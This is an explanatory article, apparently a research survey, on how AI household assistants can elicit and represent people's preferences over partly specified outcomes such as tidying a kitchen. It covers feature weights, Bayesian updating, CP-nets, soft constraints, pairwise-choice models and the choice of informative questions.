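# Eliciting human preferences over open-ended, partly specified outcomes for AI assistants

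## Why an assistant cannot list every outcome a person might want

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them, showing them options or watching what they do. It is simplest when the options fit on a short list, and harder when a person makes a general request and leaves an assistant to work out the rest. Suppose someone tells a household assistant to "tidy the kitchen" and leaves for work. The assistant has to decide where the mugs go, whether the toaster stays on the counter, and whether the pile of post by the fruit bowl is clutter or a reminder. The person mentioned none of this, but will probably have opinions about most of it when they get home.

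In August 2026, some San Francisco residents could already hire a humanoid robot for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). Much of the research on household preferences still uses simulated or text-only homes, which limits what we can learn from it about real ones.

An outcome is a complete state of affairs that the assistant could bring about, such as one full arrangement of the kitchen. If a kitchen has 20 loose objects and each could go in any of 10 places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years. Twenty objects is also few for a kitchen. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), a standard test built around breakfast tasks, used simulated homes with 162 movable objects on average. With 10 possible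 places for each, those objects would have 10¹⁶² arrangements.

That count covers only where things end up, and the order in which they are moved multiplies it. *Neural Constraint Satisfaction* (2023) gives a toy case with seven blocks on a grid of 16 cells. The blocks can occupy only 11,440 different sets of cells. But each move takes one of seven blocks to one of nine empty cells, which gives 63 possible moves, so across all starting layouts there are at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ possible runs of seven moves. Timing and manner add still more possibilities. For example, a cook can pour in a sauce all at once or slowly, and some people care which.

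A large number of possible outcomes doesn't by itself prevent an assistant from ranking them. If a person's preference for where each object goes didn't depend on where the others go, 200 numbers (one for each object in each place) would be enough to rank all 10²⁰ arrangements. But people's preferences don't seem to be independent in this way. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged the same kitchen and living-room objects on a screen. When they explained how satisfied they were with a layout, 27% of the explanations cited keeping related things together, which makes the right place for the mugs depend on where the kettle is. A computer can still search a very large set of arrangements without listing them all. The planner in that study places one object at a time and samples possible continuations to judge which placement looks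 best. But such a search requires someone to specify beforehand which objects and places exist and what makes one arrangement better than another, and nobody has done that for "tidy the kitchen".

### Three separate difficulties

Decision theory usually starts from a set of possible outcomes and asks how a person ranks them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) argues that most interesting decision problems don't come with such a set. People choose between actions like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank", and work out for themselves which results are relevant. The paper therefore models people as choosing between short programs, expressed in their own terms, of the form "if this test holds, do a, otherwise do b". It proves that if a person's preferences over these programs satisfy certain axioms, one can construct a set of outcomes, along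 with probabilities and values, that reproduces those preferences. The outcomes are then part of how that person sees the problem. For example, whether "loaf in the bread bin" and "loaf in the bread bin, cut side down" are one outcome or two depends on who eats the bread. The theorem establishes that a suitable set exists but doesn't provide a way to find one for a particular household.

Robotics researchers have met the same problem in practice. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, points out that the objects in a home differ from those next door and change over time, and that people have complicated relationships with some of them. A robot can't work out in advance how to treat crystal glasses that someone received as a wedding present. Some objects may not belong on any of the shelves the designer had in mind. *Abstention-Aware Personalized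 Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) treats leaving an object alone as a separate decision, and observes that a household's rules and habits develop over time without anyone writing them down.

A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect list, because a request such as "Tidy the kitchen" describes only part of the result. The outcome is partly specified, and each full arrangement that fits the words is a completion. *Rearrangement* (2020), which set out a standard formal version of tidying for robots, accordingly defines the goal as a set of acceptable end states. But many completions fit the words, and the person would accept only some of them. "Prepare an omelet" leaves open whether to use butter or olive oil, what herbs to add, whether the coffee should come first, and where to eat. Spelling out all such preferences every morning would be tedious.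 Patel and colleagues gave each of their 16 invented users about 14 of them, of which five or six applied to any one task.

An assistant doesn't need to ask the person about every gap in an instruction. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions. In one, a robot must pour coffee "into a mug" when there is a ceramic mug and a glass one. Personal preference fills the gap in 42% of the pairs, common sense in 42.5% and safety in 15.5%. Because language models drafted the collection and people checked it, these shares are a poor guide to how often each kind of gap occurs in a real kitchen. The distinction is still useful, since a robot should ask which mug to use but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

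Fashae and colleagues compared their participants' layouts on a scale from 0 (no placement in common) to 1 (identical). Kitchens scored 0.33 on average and living rooms 0.22. For two people who each place 20 objects, a score of 0.33 means that about ten objects end up in the same place, so an assistant that used one person's kitchen layout as a standard answer for another would get roughly half of it right. The participants arranged objects in a rendered scene of somebody else's house, and their own kitchens might differ more or less than this.

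A person may also not know what they want. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) notes that people lack perfect introspection. Someone who has never thought about an awkward case has no preference about it to report. The way options are described can also change people's choices. Blume and colleagues recall an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% preferred radiation when the figures gave the number of patients alive at each stage, but 44% did when the same data were given as the number dead. Other preferences form during the conversation, and researchers call these constructed preferences. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", moves on to a vanilla cake for 12, and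 adds "no dairy" only after being asked a question.

These difficulties are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. If an option is missing from the list, the assistant needs a way to generate it. If the person has a view but left it out, a single question may be enough to learn it. If the person has no view yet, they will still answer the question, and the assistant may then treat their guess as fact.

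### Features, utilities and hypotheses

Since nobody can rank 10²⁰ arrangements one by one, most methods describe each arrangement by a few properties. A feature is a property on which outcomes differ and about which a person may care, such as how clear the counters are or how easily the person can reach the things they use daily. A utility is a number that stands for how much the person values an outcome. A rule that assigns such numbers is a reward function, and the commonest kind is a weighted sum:

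utility = w₁ × (clear counters) + w₂ × (easy reach)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, which say how much each feature matters to this person.

In an invented example, one kitchen layout hides nearly everything in cupboards and scores 0.9 for clear counters and 0.3 for reach. Another leaves the kettle, mugs and toaster out and scores 0.4 and 0.8. For a person who gives clear counters a weight of 0.7 and reach a weight of 0.3, the cupboard layout has a utility of 0.72 and the open one 0.52. With the weights swapped, the utilities are 0.48 and 0.68, so the open layout is better. The assistant doesn't know which weights are right, so it treats each pair as a hypothesis about what the person wants.

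A prior is the probability the assistant gives each hypothesis before it sees a piece of evidence. For example, it might give 0.6 to "mostly wants clear counters" and 0.4 to "mostly wants easy reach". The person then takes the toaster out of the cupboard and puts it back on the counter. Suppose someone who mostly wants clear counters would do this with probability 0.2, and someone who mostly wants easy reach would do it with probability 0.8. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.12 and 0.32, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.27 and 0.73. These new probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for whatever the person does next. Working systems apply the same rule to a continuous range of weights and usually to more than two features.

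The arithmetic can be wrong if its assumptions about people are wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The person keeps the knife well away from the hot stovetop and the overhead rack but, with so much to attend to, does not consistently keep it away from other people. A robot that assumes the person pays equal attention to every feature may infer that they don't much mind how close the knife gets to anyone, and more demonstrations of the same kind would strengthen that mistaken inference.

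### Features a designer fixes, and features a language model proposes

For a long time, a designer wrote a short list of features by hand, and the system learned how much weight to give each one. The list stayed fixed throughout learning. As Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) explain in *APReL*, a software library that collects methods of this kind, only the weights remain to be learned because the features are given. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes how hard it is to write features expressive enough to capture what people intend. Once robots leave the laboratory, the work of writing features can also fall on users, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that they should not have to do it for each new task.

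A more basic limit is that any finite list of features leaves out an unlimited range of things that could matter, and the system cannot learn about anything outside the list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds that this holds whether the reward function is a simple weighted sum or a large neural network. The layout study by Fashae and colleagues illustrates the problem. It describes everybody by four features: how well things fit the room, how easy it is to reach the ones in frequent use, whether related things sit together, and whether items are where most people would expect them. Only the weights differ from person to person. For four participants with contrasting priorities, a planner using their weights put between 40% and 90% of objects where the participant had put them, which is a decent result for four numbers. But between 21% and 32% of the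 written explanations raised other themes. Many of these were refinements of the four features, but appearance and the influence of other people were not. However many questions it asked, an assistant limited to those features could not learn that someone keeps the toaster in the cupboard because they find it ugly.

Large language models loosen this limit because they can propose features and goals that no designer wrote down. These programs are trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions and make suggestions in ordinary words. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had one model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two discussed a task until they had a short list of measurable features, each written as computer code. For pandemic lockdown rules,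 such a list might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. The system then learned how much weight to give each feature from comparisons between imagined results that differed in at most two features. The reward functions it produced matched the true objective better than those a language model wrote directly, even when that model had a very detailed description of the objective.

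That is one reason to let the model propose the features and use comparisons to set the weights. The tests covered lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway driving, and all of them used simulated preferences, so we don't yet know whether a model would propose the pile of post by the fruit bowl as a feature. Ma and colleagues apply the idea to goals instead of features. In their method, a language model adds candidate goals in plain sentences as a conversation goes on and drops the unlikely ones.

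An assistant that can propose what people might want may still lack information about what a particular person wants. Patel and colleagues found that agents running on language models asked too few questions and often failed to act on the answers. One of the models was Llama 3.1 70B, which newer systems have long since surpassed, and current ones may do better. The risk that a model will assume instead of asking will not go away entirely, because a model with a lot of general information about kitchens can always produce a plausible guess about a particular person's kitchen.

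### Accuracy against effort

An assistant that never asks costs the person nothing and delivers somebody's idea of a tidy kitchen. An assistant that asks about every object would get it right, and the person might as well have done the tidying. Li and colleagues put both considerations into one quantity for a procedure to make as small as possible:

α × (effort asked of the person) + β × (disagreement with the choices the person would have made)

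Effort could be the number of words the person types, and disagreement the average gap between the system's predictions and the person's own judgments on new cases. The constants α and β set how much each counts. No setting is right for everyone, since ten minutes of questions is reasonable for a kitchen the assistant will tidy every evening for years but too long for a holiday let.

The effort of answering questions quickly limits how much an assistant can learn about what a person wants. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, which is enough to halve the possibilities. Finding one favourite among 10²⁰ equally likely arrangements would take at least 67 choices, even if every question were perfectly designed and every answer were correct. Describing arrangements by their features helps because the assistant needs to learn only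 a few weights. The assistant can also use common sense to skip questions that nobody should have to answer.

The evidence comes in three main kinds. In a choice, the person picks the better of two options, which is easy but reveals little each time. In a demonstration, the person does some or all of the chore, such as putting away the first few mugs, and the assistant infers the aim. With language, the person gives an instruction, a correction or an answer, which can mention something no designer considered but often leaves out how to do the job.

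An assistant first needs a way to record a preference about an outcome that the request only partly describes, because the other steps are of little use without it. Next, it needs to learn from choices, demonstrations and language. It must then decide whether another question is worth the interruption, and act sensibly when a person has no preference yet. Researchers study the decision about whether to ask as an "assistance game", in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see. The last step is to test whether the person gives the same answers again and whether those answers predict what the person later chooses.

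## Recording a preference about an outcome that is only partly described

Someone who says "I prefer a clear counter" is comparing two large groups of kitchens, those with a clear counter and those without, and leaving everything else open. People talk this way because nobody could go through the kitchens one by one. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, argued that machines also need a language in which a preference can refer directly to a whole class of outcomes. But the assistant has to produce one kitchen, so it has to work out what that preference implies about individual kitchens.

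Suppose a kitchen varies in only three ways. The counter is clear or cluttered, the mugs are in the cupboard or on an open shelf, and the post is in a drawer or on the table. That makes 8 arrangements and 28 pairs of arrangements. After hearing the sentence about the counter, an assistant could put none, 4 or 16 of those pairs in order, depending on what the person meant.

Even a comparison that names both options can be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. They may mean a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog, but someone who already owns a cat may mean that they would like a dog as well. The same encyclopedia's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains that the logician Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished such cases by what the person has now. If someone prefers having the kettle out to having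 the toaster out, and both are on the counter, they would rather lose the toaster. If neither is out, they would rather add the kettle. If only the toaster is out, they would like to swap it for the kettle, and if only the kettle is out, they would change nothing. These cases don't show whether they would rather have both out or neither, which an assistant clearing the counter also needs to know.

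### Everything else being equal

The most cautious reading compares only kitchens that are otherwise the same. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues introduce it in *CP-nets* (2004) with a story from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that a round table was better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". In the small kitchen, four pairs of arrangements differ only in the counter, one for each combination of mugs and post. The sentence therefore orders 4 of the 28 pairs and leaves the other 24 open.

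Suppose the person adds that they prefer the mugs in the cupboard and the post in the drawer. Each of the three preferences directly orders four pairs of kitchens, which makes 12, and the assistant can order more by chaining improving flips. An improving flip changes one feature in a way the person would welcome with everything else held fixed. If a chain of improving flips leads from one kitchen to another, the second kitchen is better. For example, clearing the counter and then putting the mugs away improves the kitchen twice, so the final kitchen is better than the original. Chains of two flips order six more pairs, and a chain of three puts the best kitchen above the worst. The total is 19 ordered pairs, with nine still open.

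All nine open pairs are trade-offs. Six set one feature against another, such as a clear counter with the post on the table against a cluttered counter with the post in the drawer, and the other three set one feature against two. The share of open pairs grows quickly with the number of features. One sentence per feature orders 68% of pairs with three features, 11% with ten, and about 0.6% with 20.

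An assistant that can set every feature as it likes doesn't need the open pairs settled, because it can give each feature its preferred value. The open pairs start to matter when something rules out the best arrangement. If the cupboard has room for either the mugs or the clutter from the counter, but not both, the assistant has to choose between put-away mugs and a clear counter, and the person hasn't said which they prefer.

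Preferences about one feature often depend on another, and a CP-net (conditional preference network) records these dependencies. For each feature, the person names the other features that affect what they want, then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of the other features' values. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. In the kitchen, someone might want the mugs in the cupboard if the counter is clear, but on the open shelf if the kettle and toaster are out anyway.

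With that condition in place, the four combinations of counter and mugs fall into a single order:

1. clear counter, mugs in the cupboard
2. clear counter, mugs on the shelf
3. cluttered counter, mugs on the shelf
4. cluttered counter, mugs in the cupboard

If the preference about the post stays unconditional, the assistant can now order 22 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other six, one kitchen is better on the post and the other is better on the counter and mugs taken together. The assistant can order more pairs with the conditional preference than with the plain one because the conditional preference gives the counter priority over the mugs. The second kitchen ranks above the third because the person prefers a clear counter wherever the mugs are, even though the mugs are in the wrong place for the counter in the second kitchen and in the right place in the third. Boutilier and colleagues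 call this result somewhat surprising. A person who never meant to say that the counter matters more than the mugs may be surprised too, so an assistant would do well to show them the second and third kitchens before relying on the order.

A CP-net makes it easy to find the best completion of a request. The assistant keeps whatever the request fixes and gives every other feature its preferred value, setting each feature after the ones it depends on. If the person says "leave the toaster out today", the assistant treats the counter as cluttered and puts the mugs on the shelf. The work grows only in proportion to the number of features. Filling in the tables takes more work. If each object has ten possible places and the right place for the mugs depends on two other objects, the person has to supply 100 rankings for the mugs alone.

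CP-nets also represent some ordinary wishes badly. Suppose a person doesn't mind whether the cereal goes on the left shelf or the right, but wants the bowls beside it. A CP-net that makes the bowls depend on the cereal turns this into a contradiction. Both on the left is better than cereal on the left and bowls on the right. That second arrangement is as good as both on the right, because only the cereal moves. Both on the right is better than cereal on the right and bowls on the left, which is as good as both on the left, again because only the cereal moves. Both on the left would then have to be better than itself. The wish is reasonable, but the person doesn't mind moving the cereal only when the bowls move too, and the network assumes they don't mind even when the bowls stay put. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating two such features as one, or letting each depend on the other, although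 a network with such loops may be inconsistent. People often want to keep related things together, so a household assistant would meet this problem a lot.

*Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) distinguishes "all other things being equal" from a looser version of the same reading, "all other things being normal". Under the looser version, a preference for a clear counter doesn't apply in unusual circumstances, such as when the person is rolling out pastry. An assistant could add baking as a condition, but only if someone had thought of it.

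An assistant that runs on a language model may not notice when stated preferences leave a pair open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sets of stated preferences and asked questions that the preferences either settled or left open. Accuracy was much lower on the open questions, and close to zero in several settings. When the models compared two bundles and neither was better item by item, they nearly always chose the bundle with the single most preferred item, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. They chose that bundle even when it had only one item and the other had 20. In a kitchen, this would mean putting the counter first and using everything else only to break ties.

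An explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that option when the stated preferences determined the answer. The tests used long abstract rankings, and newer models may do better. Still, it seems safer to have an ordinary program search for chains of improving flips than to ask a model whether a preference follows from the stated ones.

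### An average over likely completions

When people compare two vague options, they may picture what each would probably turn into. Suppose option A is "put everything away" and option B is "leave the everyday things out". For one person, A is worth 10 if the mugs end up in the low cupboard and 0 if they end up in the one that needs a step stool. B is worth 7 either way. If this person thinks the low cupboard has a probability of 0.8, A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and they choose A. At 0.6, A is worth 6 and they choose B. The two options are equal at 0.7.

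Two people with identical values can therefore give opposite answers because one of them trusts the assistant to avoid the step stool. People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One person may choose B because they expect the wrong cupboard, while another is confident of the right one but likes B more and would give it a 9. An assistant that records only "prefers B" can't distinguish these two people, and if it assumes that answers reflect values alone, it will conclude that the first person dislikes cupboards.

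This reading also commits the person to very little about particular kitchens. If clear counters are better on average, then some kitchen with a clear counter beats some kitchen without one, but the assistant doesn't learn which, so it can't rank any of the 28 pairs with certainty.

The simplest remedy is to put the missing detail into the question. If the assistant offers "everything away, with the mugs in the low cupboard", the comparison is between 10 and 7, and the person no longer has to guess about cupboards. This works for one or two important details but not for all of them, since a question that fixed everything would have to describe a whole kitchen. The assistant itself also decides where the mugs go, so a person who chooses A is partly forecasting what the assistant will do and has not agreed to every version of A. As they come to trust the assistant, they may switch from B to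 A without any change in what they value.

### A goal, or a wish that can give way

"I prefer a clear counter" might also be a polite instruction. In that case it sets a goal that every kitchen with a clear counter meets and every other kitchen fails. Four arrangements meet the goal and four fail, so it orders 16 of the 28 pairs and treats the other 12 as ties. This is a much stronger commitment than the ceteris paribus one, because it ranks a clear counter with the mugs and post both in the wrong places above a cluttered counter with both in the right places. Hansson said he wasn't making this kind of claim about tables. Goals suit requirements such as "the hob must be off". Some assistants keep their goals as ordinary sentences instead of sets of states, which makes it easier to add a goal that nobody planned for.

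A soft constraint is a goal that the person would like the assistant to meet, but they accept a failure if meeting it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that helps a cook. Passing the ingredients the recipe needs is a hard constraint, and how often the robot opens the cupboards is a soft one. The hard constraints are often the same for everybody and known to the designer, so the robot only has to learn the soft ones. Soft constraints can also cover how the robot does the job, such as whether it puts out the snacks before the plates, which a description of the kitchen at the end would not capture.

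Soft constraints can conflict. If every cupboard is open at the start, a robot can't both close the doors and touch as few of them as possible. What it should do depends on the penalty for breaking each constraint. Narcomey and colleagues set these penalties equal and didn't try to learn them. Once an assistant learns them, it has a weighted sum again, since the penalty for breaking a constraint acts as the weight on a feature.

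One test of the approach used a simulated robot setting a table. A simulated person answered ten questions, each a choice between two ways of doing the job, and a neural network had to identify three preferences from the answers: the final state of the cupboards and other containers, how many of them the robot opened or closed, and the order of the work. The best network got all three right in 72% of cases when the answers contained no errors. The best result with a typical amount of error was 22%.

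Some of the difficulty comes from the questions. If a person chooses a video in which the robot both closes the cupboards and serves the snacks first, the choice doesn't show which of the two they liked. But mistaken answers caused most of the drop. When Narcomey and colleagues also accepted any prediction that fitted the error-free answers, the best score with typical error rose only to 24%. No real person took part, so it isn't clear how well either figure would apply in a home.

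### Nobody asked, or the person can't say

An open pair in the assistant's record can mean several things, including that the person is indifferent or that they haven't stated a preference. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) imagine a town whose rules let residents choose whether to keep a cat but don't mention bobcats. The town is indifferent about cats but has no recorded attitude to bobcats. Similarly, someone who says "I don't mind where the tea towels go" has let the assistant put them anywhere, but hasn't given it the same freedom with a bread bin they have never mentioned.

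Calegari and colleagues also distinguish two ways a CP-net can leave outcomes unranked. In a drawing of the outcomes, each arrangement is a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever a single improving flip leads from one to the other. After the sentence about the counter alone, the eight arrangements form four separate pairs of dots. Arrangements in different pieces of the drawing are strongly incomparable, because the person has said nothing about some of the features on which they differ. After one sentence on each feature, the drawing is in one piece. The nine pairs still unranked are now weakly incomparable, meaning the person has stated a preference on every feature but has not ranked these combinations. Calegari and colleagues consider weak incomparability easier to fix, since the person already knows about all the features and only needs to say how they relate to each other.

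That is probably right for mugs and post, but it may be wrong where the person has thought about both features and still can't weigh them against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences says that some gaps in a person's preferences can be filled in only one way once the person reflects or learns more. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Some can never be filled, because the options have merits that the person can't compare on a common scale. A CP-net represents all of these cases the same way, so the assistant can't tell from it whether another question would help.

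Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a single utility scale can't represent permanent gaps in a person's preferences. If every option has a number, any two options are either ranked or tied, so the scale can't record that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. They cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best an approximation. They also object that a number leaves out a person's reasons, which makes it hard to predict what the person would want in a new situation.

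A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Someone who finds two kitchens equally good should choose whichever one comes with a cleaner oven. If they still can't decide, the kitchens were probably not tied. Someone torn between displaying their grandmother's china and having room to cook may well have such a gap, and asking again won't get the assistant an answer. The assistant could show both layouts and let the person choose, without treating the choice as a general rule.

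### Why keep a scale anyway

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give good reasons for using numbers. A list of every comparison a person has made would be very long and offer little guidance about a kitchen the assistant had never seen. A few weights are compact and apply to any arrangement. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Most tidying seems to be like that, since few people have deep commitments about where mugs go. An assistant also has to leave the kitchen in some state, which settles the trade-offs one way or another. A scale at least makes the trade-off explicit, so the person can correct it.

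An assistant can also keep the scale but leave some outcomes unranked, by using a range of weights instead of a single set. In the earlier example, the cupboard layout scores 0.9 for clear counters and 0.3 for easy reach, while the open layout scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the two weights add up to one, the cupboard layout has the higher total whenever the weight on clear counters is above 0.5. If the person's values are compatible with any weight from 0.55 to 0.7, the assistant ranks the cupboard layout first. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, the assistant leaves the two unranked, because the better layout depends on the weight.

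An assistant should treat such a range differently from ordinary uncertainty about the right weight, though the two look alike. If the person has a definite weight that the assistant doesn't know, asking another question will help, and the assistant can use an average weight until then. If the person hasn't settled on a weight, or can't, an average doesn't represent their preference.

### Four numbers for a household

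The late-2025 study by Fashae and colleagues shows what a scale can and can't capture about a household. Its four features, called constructs, are practicality (fit with the room), habit (easy reach), semantic fit (related things together) and common sense (the places most people would expect). Each of the 63 participants did four tasks. In a kitchen and in a living room, they arranged objects from scratch and then rearranged someone else's layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and said how much they agreed with 12 statements, three for each construct, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". They never saw the names of the constructs.

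The answers grouped into four factors, which together explained 61% of the variation in responses. The factors were correlated with each other (0.30 to 0.48), and one statement about habit was also strongly linked to practicality. That makes sense, because keeping mugs beside the kettle is both habitual and practical. Adding the four scores may therefore count the same consideration twice.

A participant whose practicality rating was one standard deviation higher had about 3.0 times the odds of reporting higher satisfaction. The figure was 3.1 for semantic fit, 1.9 for habit, and 1.6 for common sense, though the result for common sense was not statistically significant. Yet participants rated habit higher than semantic fit. The margins of error are wide, but the constructs people say guided them may not be the ones most closely associated with their satisfaction. Fashae and colleagues took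 each person's weights from those ratings, so their planner may give too little weight to keeping related things together.

The planner's results depend on more than the weights, because it also learned the usual spots, frequently used items and related objects from placements in the first task of each room. Fashae and colleagues then compared its layouts with those from the second task. They reported results for four chosen participants with ten objects each, but no comparison with a planner that used somebody else's weights, so the 40% to 90% match doesn't show how much the personal weights contributed.

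The planner mistakenly put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants, and a box of crackers in the fridge for a kitchen participant whose weight on common sense was only 0.08. When participants explained their placements, they seldom cited common sense alone, and Fashae and colleagues suggest that it works as a filter, ruling out some places before people use the other considerations to choose among the rest. If so, the record should treat common sense as a constraint, because the other three considerations can always outweigh it when it is one term in a sum.

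### What to choose when

| How the assistant records "I prefer a clear counter" | Pairs ordered, of 28 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Other things equal | 4 | The person has stated a general liking, and the assistant can usually satisfy all such likings at once |
| Better on average | 0 | The person compared two vague options, and the assistant can't ask about the missing details |
| Goal | 16 | Failure is unacceptable, whatever else goes well |
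| One term in a weighted sum | 28, once all the weights are known (apart from ties) | Wishes conflict often, and the person is willing to trade them off |

The ceteris paribus reading is the best default for an offhand remark because it commits the person to the least while still giving the assistant definite information. Treating the remark as a goal would be riskier, because the assistant might empty the counter at the expense of everything else the person likes about the kitchen.

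An assistant will probably need to combine several methods. It can first rule out unsafe or absurd outcomes, then use conditional preferences to fill in what the request left open, and use weights only when limited space or time forces a trade-off. For each pair of outcomes that remains unranked, it should also record whether the person said they didn't mind, was never asked, or tried to answer and couldn't. The assistant needs this distinction, which a single number would hide, to decide whether to go ahead, ask a question or leave the choice to the person.

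## Learning from choices between two options

A person's remarks leave many pairs of kitchens unranked. An assistant can fill some of the gaps by producing two options, showing them side by side and asking which one the person prefers. It records the choice, updates its probabilities for what the person wants, and repeats the process with a new pair. The options are usually pictures, video clips or animations, because the assistant can't set up two real kitchens at once.

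People seem to find it easier to compare two results than to rate one. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people guide a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. People who rated one result at a time took more rounds to finish than people who compared two.

### From a choice to a probability

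People sometimes pick the option they like less, because they overlooked something or hardly cared. Most systems allow for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options for this person, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the utilities. With no gap, the person chooses A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises the probability to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

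Suppose A is a kitchen with the kettle and mugs on the counter, and B is the same kitchen with both in a cupboard. The assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that the person mostly wants easy reach or that they mostly want clear counters. If they mostly want easy reach, A has an advantage of 1, so they would choose it with probability 0.73. If they mostly want clear counters, A has a disadvantage of 1, and the probability is 0.27. When the person chooses A, the probability of "easy reach" rises to 0.73. If they then choose A again, it rises to 0.88, but if they choose B, it goes back to 0.5.

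If A had an advantage of 1 under both hypotheses, the person would be equally likely to pick A under either one, so the assistant would learn nothing from the choice about which hypothesis was right.

The size of the gap also depends on how consistent we assume people are. With a gap of 1, three choices of A in a row raise the probability of "easy reach" from 0.5 to 0.95. With a gap of 0.2, the same increase takes 15 choices. A designer who overestimates people's consistency will build an assistant that becomes confident too soon. People can be surprisingly inconsistent, and sometimes don't notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose.

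The basic model also doesn't allow the answers "I don't mind" or "I can't tell". Ou and colleagues found that people ranking several options ticked "I don't know" more often when they couldn't mark a tie. To distinguish indifference from uncertainty, an assistant should therefore offer both answers.

### Choosing the next pair

One approach is to ask about the pair of options for which the person's choice is hardest to predict, because that answer provides the most information. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, if p is the probability that the person chooses option A, the information in the answer is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9.

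But two identical kitchens would also split the answers evenly, and asking about them would be pointless. Information gain avoids this problem. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about what the person wants, and the assistant can calculate it in two parts:

information gain = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew what the person wanted)

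For identical kitchens, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the kettle and mugs, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.84, because even someone who wants easy reach picks the other kitchen 27% of the time. The gain is 0.16 bits, so the assistant would need about six such questions to match one perfect yes-or-no answer. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, the gain would be 0.72 bits. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the assistant can't predict. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) constructs new pairs that are informative and that people can answer with confidence, instead of picking from a fixed collection. The gain doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the assistant does.

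Optimal design, a branch of statistics about planning experiments, gives a formula for the case where the assistant is learning weights on features. One common version scores each pair by

log(1 + p(1 − p) × V)

where V is the assistant's uncertainty about the utility gap between the two options. If its uncertainties about the weights are independent, V is the sum, over all features, of the squared difference between the options times the variance of that feature's weight. Suppose the variance is 4 for clear counters and 0.1 for easy reach, and p is 0.5. A pair that differs by 1 in clear counters alone scores 0.69, and a pair that differs by 1 in easy reach alone scores 0.02. As answers come in, the variance for clear counters falls and questions about other features become more worthwhile.

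No formula can find a good question if none of the available pairs is informative. In a kitchen with plenty of cupboard space, one layout can keep the counters clear and everything within reach, so people with very different priorities might choose it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the scene as well as the options. The program draws many possible sets of weights from its current estimate of the person's priorities and keeps a varied selection. It works out what the robot should do under each set, then finds the most informative pair among the results. It repeats this in different imagined scenes, such as a table with the objects moved around, and asks about the most informative pair it finds overall. The kitchen equivalent would be to imagine a single small cupboard, so that the person has to choose between clear counters and easy reach.

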